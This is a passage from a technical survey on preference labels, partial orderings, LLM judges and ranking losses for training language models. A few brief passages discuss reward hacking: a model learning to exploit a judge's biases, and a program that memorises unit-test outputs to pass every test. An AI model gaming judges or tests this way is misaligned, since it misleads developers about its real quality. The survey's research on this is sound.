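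Another way to get a partial ordering is to label each response as acceptable or not and rank the acceptable ones higher, but labellers' standards may change over time. For the same pairs of unchanged models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had apparently raised their standards without changing their minds about which model was better, so developers shouldn't mix acceptability labels collected a year apart.

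### Careless errors and real disagreement

Two labellers may disagree because one misread a response or because they prefer different things. Collecting a few more labels can correct for the misreading, but it won't remove a difference in preference.

Developers can check for careless labelling by repeating items or including some with an obvious answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. When the responses were identical, 46 of 48 ratings were the maximum, so at most a few labellers could have been clicking at random.

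Some low agreement comes from errors that better checking can remove. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier version of NVIDIA's dataset, kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor reviewed every annotation at least twice. The vendor and the researchers discarded about half the annotations.

Filtering out disagreement can also raise agreement figures, even when the labellers are no more reliable. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar verdicts on each pair, and dropped pairs where those three were still far apart and pairs that averaged zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. But if five labellers chose at random between "response 1 is slightly better" and "response 2 is slightly better", at least three would always make the same choice, so the filter would keep those three and their agreement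 would be perfect.

When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, labellers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer differences than scores do, but the same filter weakens that evidence. With the filter, coin tosses would produce a consistent preference in 25% of cases with three labellers, 63% with four and 100% with five. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, in which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 graded pairs, has a kappa of 0.890, but that figure comes from similarly filtered labels.

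Real disagreement is common even among trained labellers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual verdicts in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the second of which has four labellers per pair. Excluding pairs where every labeller chose a tie or only a slight preference, labellers preferred opposite responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. The table shows the more common causes of disagreement in a sample of these pairs, each of which could have several.

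| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influenced over 75% of disagreements between labellers. Three of the researchers assigned the causes by reading the examples, without asking the labellers, and agreed only moderately on which causes applied. For example, a labeller who seemed to prefer short answers may not have read the long one. Even so, most of these causes look more like differences in taste than mistakes.

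In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, labellers reported significant preferences for opposite responses. These are closer to incomparable pairs, since each labeller saw a clear difference, but averaging the grades makes them look like ties. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted nearly as clear a winner for divided pairs as for pairs with high agreement, so a language model trained with these reward models would learn to satisfy one side.

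In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each pair of responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor. Their opinions often varied widely. If half the population prefers one metaphor, another thousand labels will only measure the even split more precisely. It would be more useful to find out who prefers what. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides some data for this, including 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people.

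### Deriving a partial ordering from several labellers

With several labellers per prompt, a developer can keep only the pairs on which enough of them agree. Suppose three people rank the five entailment candidates, where A, B and C have the right label:

- Labeller 1: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E
- Labeller 2: B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D ≻ E
- Labeller 3: C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ E ≻ D

All three labellers ranked every right answer above every wrong one, so they agreed on six pairs. They split two to one on the other four. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each labeller's ranking is consistent. If three labellers ranked three responses at random, such a cycle would occur once in 18 times on average.

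*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes an open dataset built by over 13,500 volunteers. The project required three rankings per prompt and merged them with a method called ranked pairs, which adds pairwise preferences one at a time, starting with those held by the most people. The method skips any preference that would complete a cycle, and the preferences it has added determine the final ranking.

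Here, the method adds the six unanimous preferences first. It then adds two of the three preferences in the cycle and skips the last. Those three have equal support, so an arbitrary tie-break decides whether the ranking starts with A, B or C. The table compares this method with two ways of keeping only a partial ordering.

| Rule | Result | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs only | {A, B, C} ≻ {D, E} | 6 |
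| Majority, with the cycle merged into one group | {A, B, C} ≻ D ≻ E | 7 |
| Ranked pairs | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E, for example | 10 |

Ranked pairs produces a usable list, but the list doesn't show that A ranks above B because of a two-to-one vote and a tie-break. A developer who wants a partial ordering should probably put the responses in the cycle into one group, because the labellers' majority preferences don't put them in a consistent order.

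Requiring a large enough majority for each preference rules out cycles. In a cycle of m responses, a labeller with a consistent ranking can agree with at most m − 1 of the m preferences. If more than (m − 1)/m of the labellers supported each preference, at least one labeller would have to agree with all m, which is impossible. With five candidates, ruling out cycles therefore requires a threshold above 80%, which for three labellers means unanimity.

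Any threshold below unanimity may still leave gaps in the ordering. If 9 out of 10 people prefer A to B and 9 out of 10 prefer B to C, as few as 8 may prefer A to C. A 90% rule would drop the preference for A over C, and the developer would have to put it back because the other two preferences imply it.

Requiring labellers to be unanimous excludes more items as the number of labellers grows. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five labellers gave the same rating to only about 25% of items. With three labellers, unanimity is a weak test, because three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree a quarter of the time.

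### When noisy comparisons are worth keeping

The main objection to this filtering is that noisy comparisons still contain some information, which adds up over enough of them. Agreement filters also use up labels that could have covered more prompts. The table shows the expected results of using three labellers' time in different ways, assuming independent judgements and, as before, 95% accuracy on the eight clear pairs and 55% on the two close ones.

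| Use of three labellers | Right judgements | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, unanimous pairs only | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Same prompt, majority on every pair | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Three prompts, every pair | 26.1 | 3.9 |
| Three prompts, clear pairs only | 22.8 | 1.2 |

Spreading the labellers over three prompts gives about three times as many correct judgements, but also more wrong ones. The last row, which needs only one labeller per prompt, looks like the best compromise if people can recognise close pairs and mark them as ties or slight preferences. The results from Llama 2 and the memory study suggest that they can, at least roughly.

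The close pairs in the third row add 3.3 right judgements and 2.7 wrong ones. A judgement that is right 55% of the time carries about 0.007 bits of information, a hundredth of the 0.71 bits in one that is right 95% of the time. Lee's rule of thumb for comparing two models is that a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual significance level requires about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance of the true preference rate from one half. That is about 13 judgements for a rate of 95% and over 1,000 for a rate of 55%.

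A model can pool evidence across prompts, even though nobody will collect 1,000 labels comparing B with C. If clearer explanations win 55% of close comparisons, thousands of such pairs could teach the model to write slightly clearer explanations. A Bradley–Terry loss can represent this weak preference because the score gap that minimises it is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, compared with 2.9 for a 95% preference. The objection therefore holds when there is a lot of data, the close pairs have something in common, and the labelling errors are independent.

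Combining labels from several people does not remove errors that those people share. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they had read the second more recently. Randomising the order of the responses would cancel that bias across the dataset, but collecting more labels would not remove a shared habit of mistaking length for quality.

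## How reliable are orderings from rules, automatic checks and stronger models?

Most of the training experiments described so far used orderings from rules or models, which cost far less than human labels. A rule also orders the same responses the same way every time, so its errors are consistent, and a model trained on its orderings can learn to repeat them.

### What the common rules order

The table shows four common rules. For the source rule, we assume GPT-3.5 wrote candidate B in the entailment example and Llama-2-7b wrote C, D and E.

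| Rule | Ordering | Pairs left open | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a reference text | Usually full | Exact ties only | Copies the reference's faults |
| Right or wrong label | {A, B, C} ≻ {D, E} | All pairs with the same verdict | Accepts lucky guesses |
| Unit tests passed | Groups by number of tests passed | Programs with equal counts | Misses bugs that no test covers |
| Source of the response | A ≻ B ≻ {C, D, E} | Responses from the same source | Teaches the source's style |

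The source rule leaves C, a right answer, unordered against the wrong answers D and E.

### Overlap with a reference

BRIO ordered summaries by their ROUGE overlap with a reference, which only makes sense if the reference is good. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) found that the references in two news datasets are often poor. They are highlights or opening sentences that accompany an article, so they may contain facts that the article lacks.

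Lee and colleagues measured each summary's faithfulness to the article with QAFactEval, which checks a summary by question answering, and G-Eval, which uses a language model's rating. The table shows results for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

| Summaries | ROUGE-1 | QAFactEval (F1) | G-Eval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.24 | 80.6 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 47.74 | 65.9 | 4.45 |
| BRIDO | 45.81 | 75.5 | 4.55 |
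| References | – | 48.6 | 4.43 |

BRIO's training made BART's summaries more like the references, which raised the ROUGE score and lowered QAFactEval by almost 15 points. BRIDO, the alternative that Lee and colleagues propose, orders the N candidates mainly by their overlap with each other:

score(Sᵢ) = [Σⱼ≠ᵢ ROUGE(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) + α · ROUGE(Sᵢ, reference)] / (N − 1 + α)

BRIDO orders candidates by their agreement with each other and with the reference, where α sets the weight of the reference. This assumes that true details recur across candidates while invented ones vary. BRIDO regained about two thirds of what BRIO had lost on QAFactEval, though BART without a ranking loss still scored highest. On G-Eval, BRIDO scored highest, so whether the ranking loss helped at all depends on the measure. Ordering by agreement also fails when most candidates make the same mistake.

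### Right answers and passed tests

A right answer can come from bad reasoning or from luck. Entailment questions have three labels, so guessing gives the right one about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7b, which wrote most of the candidates in RESCUE, was 33.31% accurate before training, no better than guessing. A right label from this model is therefore weak evidence of a sound explanation. The label rule may have worked in RESCUE largely because the test also measured labels.

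Llama-2-7b and GPT-3.5 also answered "neutral" too often. If all four model responses are "neutral" and that label is correct, the label rule gives no pairs. If the label is wrong, the rule gives A ≻ {B, C, D, E}, the same ordering as putting the human answer first.

A developer can rank programs by how many unit tests each one passes, as GraphDPO's developers did. The ranking's reliability depends on the tests. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten randomly chosen tests, so it would often tie with a correct program. With fifty tests, the chance falls to 8%. A worse case is a program that stores the tests' expected outputs without solving the problem, because it passes every test and ranks above a genuine attempt that fails one.

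### Ordering by source

A rule that ranks responses by their source needs no check on the responses themselves. Geng and colleagues used one successfully when they trained a model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a smaller model. However, the trained model can satisfy such an ordering by copying any difference between the sources, even one unrelated to quality. In the RESCUE data, human explanations averaged ten tokens fewer than GPT-3.5's and used rarer words, so ranking them first also rewards brevity and unusual wording.

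Devine compared a source rule with a judge. Training on pairs that always preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's raised the model's MT-Bench score from 7.42 to 7.57, while training on the responses that GPT-4 had ranked best and worst raised it from 7.42 to 7.71. Devine attributes the difference to the greater variety of models in the judged pairs. Another likely reason is that the source rule is often wrong. GPT-4's average place among the seven models, by its own judgement, works out at 2.6, and GPT-3.5's at 4.8, so GPT-3.5 could still have done better on many prompts.

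### Making candidates of varied quality

A rule can only order candidates that differ, and samples from one model are often alike. The simplest remedy is to sample at a higher temperature or from several models. Song and colleagues found that a mixture of models helped, but the model being trained may then learn to recognise responses from the weakest model instead of differences in quality. This may have happened with the data of Haldar and colleagues.

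Wang and colleagues devised two other methods. The first, response flipping, makes a new candidate from an existing one in two steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the explanation so that it has the opposite meaning. For example, "The to-go packages may not be from lunch" becomes a statement that they probably are.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo reads the original question with the reversed explanation and supplies a label. In the example, "neutral" becomes "entailment".

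Flipping is a cheap way to get labels that the models rarely choose by themselves. It raised accuracy for all five orderings only when there were 2,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that flipping changes the distribution of the responses. It may also leave traces of GPT-4's wording, which the model could learn to associate with wrong answers.

The second method, described earlier for questions about several passages, has Llama-2-7b answer from one passage at a time. The wrong answers are plausible because a search system picks distractors that are relevant to the question. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the model names Wilhelm Röntgen from one passage and Ernest Lawrence, the 1939 winner, from another.

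A stricter version of the ordering also uses the passage each response came from to handle lucky guesses, ranking right answers from the correct passage above right answers from a distractor. Wang and colleagues don't report an experiment that isolates the effect of either choice.

### Three ways to ask a stronger model

When no rule applies, a stronger model can judge the responses. Training on its judgements is a form of distillation, because the trained model learns the stronger model's preferences. There are three common formats:

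- **Scored judging** gives each response a number. Eight responses need eight calls, and equal scores leave pairs unordered.
- **Pairwise judging** compares two responses at a time. Eight responses make 28 pairs, or 56 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the verdicts may form a cycle.
- **Listwise judging** ranks all the responses in one call. The result is always a consistent list, even if the judge's preferences are not consistent.

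Two datasets from 2023 show the older practice. In Nectar, GPT-4 ranked the seven responses to each prompt once. In UltraFeedback, it scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Averaging UltraFeedback's four scores produces a single ranking, but it also orders responses that are arguably incomparable. A response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 5 on the other three criteria averages 4.25, so it ranks above one that scores 4 on all four. A stricter rule would order two responses only if one scored at least as high as the other on every criterion, which would leave this pair unordered.

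Judges have improved a lot since then. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them with built-in reasoning turned off. The table shows how often some of them chose the correct response on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs with objectively right answers. The paper also measured position bias on MT-Bench, showing each judge every pair in both orders. Position bias is the difference between 50% and the share of times a judge picks the response in a given position.

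| Judge | Released | Correct on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 64.5% | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 80.4% | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 8.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 3.8 points |

GPT-4o judged only two thirds of these pairs correctly, which is a reason to be wary of how older datasets rank responses to difficult prompts. The best judges of early 2026 were nearly as reliable as a correctness check.

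Preferences are harder to judge. MT-Bench's human preference labels include ties. The 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs not labelled as ties, yet kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this seems to explain only part of it. With their chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure excludes and kappa apparently includes. If so, even the best judges are poor at recognising pairs that people consider equal, which are the pairs a partial ordering should leave unordered.

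Pairwise judging has also become much cheaper. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of these models with seven ordinary LLM judges. The decision models' accuracy was close to that of the 2026 LLM judges, which typically cost 37 times as much. For 10,000 prompts with five responses each, judging every pair in both orders takes 200,000 calls. At the study's prices, that would cost about $8 with Jev, one of the decision models, and about $1,460 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

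These models can also detect bad reasoning that a label check misses. One test corrupted the reasoning in the better of two answers but left its correct result unchanged. The typical decision model then lowered its probability for that answer by 0.83.

### Position bias

Position bias used to be the best-known weakness of LLM judges, but it has shrunk considerably. Lukassen and colleagues measured it as the share of verdicts that changed when two responses swapped places, beyond the share that changed when the same prompt was repeated. It was at most 6 in 100 for the five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. All eight decision models still had a position bias, of up to 24 in 100, although the prompt said to ignore the order.

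Repeating a question with the responses in the same order does not reveal position bias, because the judge can give the same biased verdict each time. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge (0.992) and also the largest position bias.

The usual precaution is to judge each pair in both orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a common version, which counts a win only if both verdicts agree and otherwise records a tie. Ties leave some pairs unordered, so the judge produces partial orderings. Across the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. At these rates, one or two of the ten pairs among five responses would be left unordered.

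A judge can compare each pair twice, with the positions swapped, and disagreements can be counted as ties. This removes the effect of a fixed preference for one position, but not of random choices. Suppose a judge can't tell two responses apart and picks the first one shown 70% of the time. Its two verdicts will disagree in 58% of cases, which become ties. In the other 42%, the pair gets an arbitrary order.

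### Repeating the ranking

Devine collected five GPT-4 rankings for each prompt, which guards against chance agreement better than two verdicts do, because five coin tosses all agree only 6% of the time. He shuffled the responses each time, so the repetitions also exposed position bias. He also shuffled the order in which GPT-4 explained its assessments and let it mark responses as equal.

Kendall's W, his measure of agreement, has this formula for m rankings of n responses:

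W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

S is the sum of the squared differences between each response's total rank over the m rankings and the average of these totals. If GPT-4 ranks the entailment candidates A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E three times and A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ E ≻ D twice, the totals are 5, 12, 13, 22 and 23, with an average of 15, so S is 226 and W is 0.90. Swapping the two close pairs, B with C and D with E, in two of the five rankings therefore lowers W by only about 0.1 from the value of 1 it has when all the rankings agree.

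Devine chose his training pair by combining the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each response points according to its place in each ranking. In this example the pair is A and E, although E finishes only one point behind D. Keeping only the pairs that all five rankings order the same way gives a partial ordering, A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E}. This is the hybrid ordering from RESCUE, obtained here without labels.

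Training on the most consistent half of the prompts gave an MT-Bench score of 7.91, compared with 7.47 for a random half. Selecting prompts by consistency needs five times as many ranking calls, though it saves some compute in training. It also can't detect errors that GPT-4 makes every time.

### Inserting responses among ordered anchors

*RankBuffer* (2026) addresses the cost of judging when a model generates new responses throughout reinforcement learning. It keeps some earlier responses to each prompt as anchors, ordered from worst to best. In the main experiment, each prompt started with four anchors from Nectar, and the model generated eight new responses at a time. Each set of eight goes through four steps:

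1. The judge reads the anchors and one new response, and decides where the response belongs. Four anchors create five intervals.
2. If several responses fall in the same interval, the judge ranks them against each other.
3. The intervals and the rankings inside them together form a full ordering. The eight responses get evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, which go into GRPO.
4. Some of the new responses become anchors. These include any that extend the scale at either end, and the middle response of a crowded interval. Anchors that have had no new responses near them for three passes through the data drop out.

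The experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and assistance.

| Source of the reward | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, GRPO | 31,400 | 25 million | 53.06 |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 103,000 | 188 million | 56.38 |
| RRC-SCR, another method using all pairs | 104,000 | 201 million | 57.71 |
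| RankBuffer | 36,900 | 89 million | 57.27 |
| RankBuffer without step 2 | 31,000 | 74 million | 54.34 |

RankBuffer nearly matched the best pairwise method with about a third as many judge calls. It still used more than three times as many tokens as scoring each response separately, because the judge has to read the anchors with every response.

The last row shows the results for a partial ordering. Without step 2, responses in the same interval share a rank, so the ordering is grouped. The score fell by almost three points, and results on all four benchmarks got worse. Ranking the responses inside each interval avoided this loss with only about 1.5 extra calls per prompt.

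However, responses in the same interval may still differ clearly in quality, especially as the model improves and many of its responses beat the top anchor. The judge that supplied the rewards also scored all four benchmarks, so learning any consistent bias in its close calls would count as an improvement. Using a different judge for the benchmarks would have made this result more convincing. The scores also vary quite a lot between settings. Updating the anchors raised the average by 2.3 points when they came from Nectar, but lowered it by 1.2 when they came from the model's own responses.

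### Inconsistent preferences

The standard explanation of a judge's inconsistency is noise around a single ordering, which enough repetition would recover. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models repeatedly compared all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life.

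If each item has a fixed score and every choice adds the same kind of independent noise, the win rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models' choices violated this rule far more than noise could explain. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and item order fixed.

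Some violations were true cycles. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Violations can also occur without a cycle. If A beat C 65% of the time in the example above, the rates would break the rule but still give the order A ≻ B ≻ C.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent orderings, much as a group of voters does. Such a mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. One small model's choices about city populations needed nearly five orderings even though those questions have right answers, so a mixture does not always reflect a conflict of values. Gemma 4 31B's choices needed only one ordering in three of the four tasks.

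None of these tasks involved judging responses to a prompt, so the evidence for judges is indirect. If judges behave the same way, repeating the judgments more times would measure the mixture more precisely but wouldn't reveal a single correct order. A listwise judge's output wouldn't show the conflict, because it has to be a list.

### Comparisons that have no answer

A good judge should also recognise when the information doesn't settle a comparison. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b can do this. The models read someone's stated preferences and answered questions about them, including some questions with no determinate answer. They were much less accurate on those questions than on the others, and in several settings their accuracy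 was close to zero.

One task compared bundles of items. If someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to d, it doesn't follow that they prefer {a, d} to {b, c}. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best item, even when that item was alone in its bundle and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. Similarly, if one response is clearer and another is more thorough, a judge might settle on one quality and ignore the rest.

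In another task, models read a partial ordering as a list of comparisons and had to decide whether one item ranked above another. The answer follows only if a chain of comparisons connects the two. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer when no chain existed. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b made the opposite mistake of declaring items incomparable before finding the chain that connected them.

Offering "not enough information" as an option helped in some tasks, but it also led Claude to choose that option when the information given did determine the answer. A tie option in a judge's prompt may therefore produce a partial ordering that leaves responses tied when one is better. Hosseini and colleagues tested reasoning about stated preferences, which is easier to mark than a judgement of quality. Newer models may also do better.

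### The judge's tastes

Leaving doubtful pairs unordered works best if the judge can identify them, and a simple way to do this is to use a decision model's probabilities. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could therefore train only on the pairs with high-probability verdicts. The threshold has to suit the judge, since the decision model Solar Decide's average confidence was 90% on a set of preference data, but it was right only 67% of the time.

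High confidence did little to rule out two biases. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 41%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 81%. The 2026 LLM judges had both biases too. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because the rewriting could have made the answers less clear, and an invented citation is a good reason to distrust an answer.

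The evidence on how length affects judges' verdicts is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a length bias in three of four judges. The exception was Skywork, which Haldar and colleagues used to rank their responses. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five LLM judges from 2026 in their tests penalised a better answer for padding. A developer who picks a judge by its overall agreement with people could easily miss such differences.

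The model in training can learn these preferences. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the model may learn to exploit a judge's biases without improving its responses. With the judges described here, it might learn to write in a flat tone and leave out citations, including real ones. Some of these preferences can also pass through several models. RankBuffer's judge followed scoring criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had written based on GPT-4's rankings in Nectar.

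Adding a second judge may not help much, because the decision models and the 2026 LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts (the correlation between the two groups was 0.95). Training on the order alone offers some protection compared with training on scores. For several biases, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without reversing the verdict. That shift would affect training with a method that weights pairs by the gap between scores, as LiPO does.

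## Do losses that leave responses unordered train better models?

The ordering A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E} does not rank B against C or D against E. A loss built from separate pairs, such as the hinge loss or DPO, can leave these two pairs out. Some other losses push the scores in each pair together, which is appropriate only if the responses are really tied, and others add up the probabilities of all the full rankings that the ordering allows. The usual Plackett–Luce loss requires a full ranking, so someone has to choose an order for these pairs, at random if necessary.

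### Ties

DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which has no outcome for a tie. Chen and colleagues replaced it with two older models that do. Let d be the gap between the log-ratio scores of two responses, s(y₁) − s(y₂). In the Rao–Kupper model, α is the judges' threshold of perception:

P(y₁ wins) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning, and ν sets how common ties are:

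P(y₁ wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−d/2) · P(y₁ wins)

The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's decision. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 and ν to 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

A tie is most probable when d is zero, so training on a tied pair lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. Ordinary DPO has a similar effect if a coin toss decides which tied response counts as the winner. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average push is then ½ tanh(d/2). The table compares the three pushes, treating the entailment scores as log-ratio scores.

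| Gap between the tied responses | Davidson | DPO with a coin toss | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (B and C) | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 (D and E) | 0.087 | 0.168 | 0.260 |
| 3.0 | 0.318 | 0.453 | 0.854 |

Chen and colleagues tested the tie models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, and scored them with BLEURT, a learned measure of closeness to a reference translation. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they scored the summaries with a model already trained with DPO and counted the pair with the smallest score gap for each prompt as tied.

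Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, lowered quality on both tasks. Both tie models avoided this drop, reaching about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model. At a given distance from the reference model, their quality was higher than ordinary DPO's, so a stronger penalty on that distance would not have brought ordinary DPO to the same result.

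The next table shows the score gaps on new translation pairs for β = 0.1.

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of the gap, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs only, the model often gave a preference probability close to 1 to one of two translations with nearly identical scores. Leaving ties out of training therefore doesn't keep the model's own scores for tied responses close, and a developer who wants a model that recognises ties has to train on some. Output quality, though, differed little whether Chen and colleagues modelled the ties or discarded them.

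Moya and colleagues use ties for a better reason, to correct consistent errors in the labels. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset usually contain more emojis. A model trained with DPO will learn to favour emojis, and more data of the same kind won't help. To correct this, they copy a preferred response, remove the emojis, and train on the original and the copy as a tie. Since the two differ only in emojis, the tie reduces the model's preference for emojis.

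A tie has no effect if the model already scores the two responses equally, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest score gaps. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with test pairs in which the better response usually had fewer emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 ties chosen this way and 59.3% with 500 chosen at random. On a second task, recommending hotels, the accuracies were 92.1% and 74.6%. The same approach might counter a judge's bias towards length or against citations, but it requires an edit known to leave quality unchanged. Shortening an answer, unlike removing emojis, may change its quality.

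### Groups: GraphDPO

GraphDPO draws an arrow from each response to every response it beats, with no arrow between responses in the same group. For each response that beats at least one other, the loss measures how probable it is as the best choice among itself and the responses it beats:

ℓᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + Σ exp(sⱼ))], summing over every response j that i beats

GraphDPO loss = the average of ℓᵢ over the responses that beat at least one other

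With two responses, this is the DPO loss. For A ≻ {B, C} ≻ {D, E}, it works out as follows.

| Response | Chosen from | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D, E | 0.162 | 1.82 |
| B | B, D, E | 0.377 | 0.98 |
| C | C, D, E | 0.331 | 1.11 |
| Average | | | 1.30 |

The loss is 1.30 whether a labeller would have preferred B or C. A model that scored all five responses equally would have a loss of 1.27, so by this measure the example model is slightly worse than one with no preferences. The Plackett–Luce loss for A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ E made it look slightly better than chance only because that ranking happens to match the model's order on both pairs left unordered.

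GraphDPO has no term comparing B with C, but it still affects the gap between them. The first training step raises C by 0.16 and B by 0.13, and lowers D by 0.38 and E by 0.19. The gap between B and C and the gap between D and E both shrink slightly, as they would with a tie loss.

Computing the loss takes three steps:

1. Add up exp(s) within each group, which gives 0.61 for {D, E} and 0.67 for {B, C}.
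2. Keep a running total from the bottom group upwards. The total is 0.61 below B and C, and 1.28 below A.
3. Calculate each response's loss from its own exp(s) and the total below it.

The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of responses, whereas the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. This saves very little time in practice, because eight responses make only 28 pairs and running the model takes up nearly all the computing time. Liu and colleagues therefore used a slower version of the calculation in their experiments.

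The experiments used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, with eight responses per prompt sampled from the model as it trained. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, MATH-500 of harder competition problems, and APPS of programming tasks. DPO used one pair from each set of eight, while SWEPO contrasts weighted groups of responses. The GraphDPO results are for the version that does not add verified solutions.

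| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| SWEPO | 91.29 | 85.00 | 67.38 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

GraphDPO leads on all three benchmarks, by margins larger than the variation between runs. On GSM8K and MATH-500, however, an answer is either right or wrong, so the graph has only two groups, and these results don't test whether a more detailed partial ordering helps.

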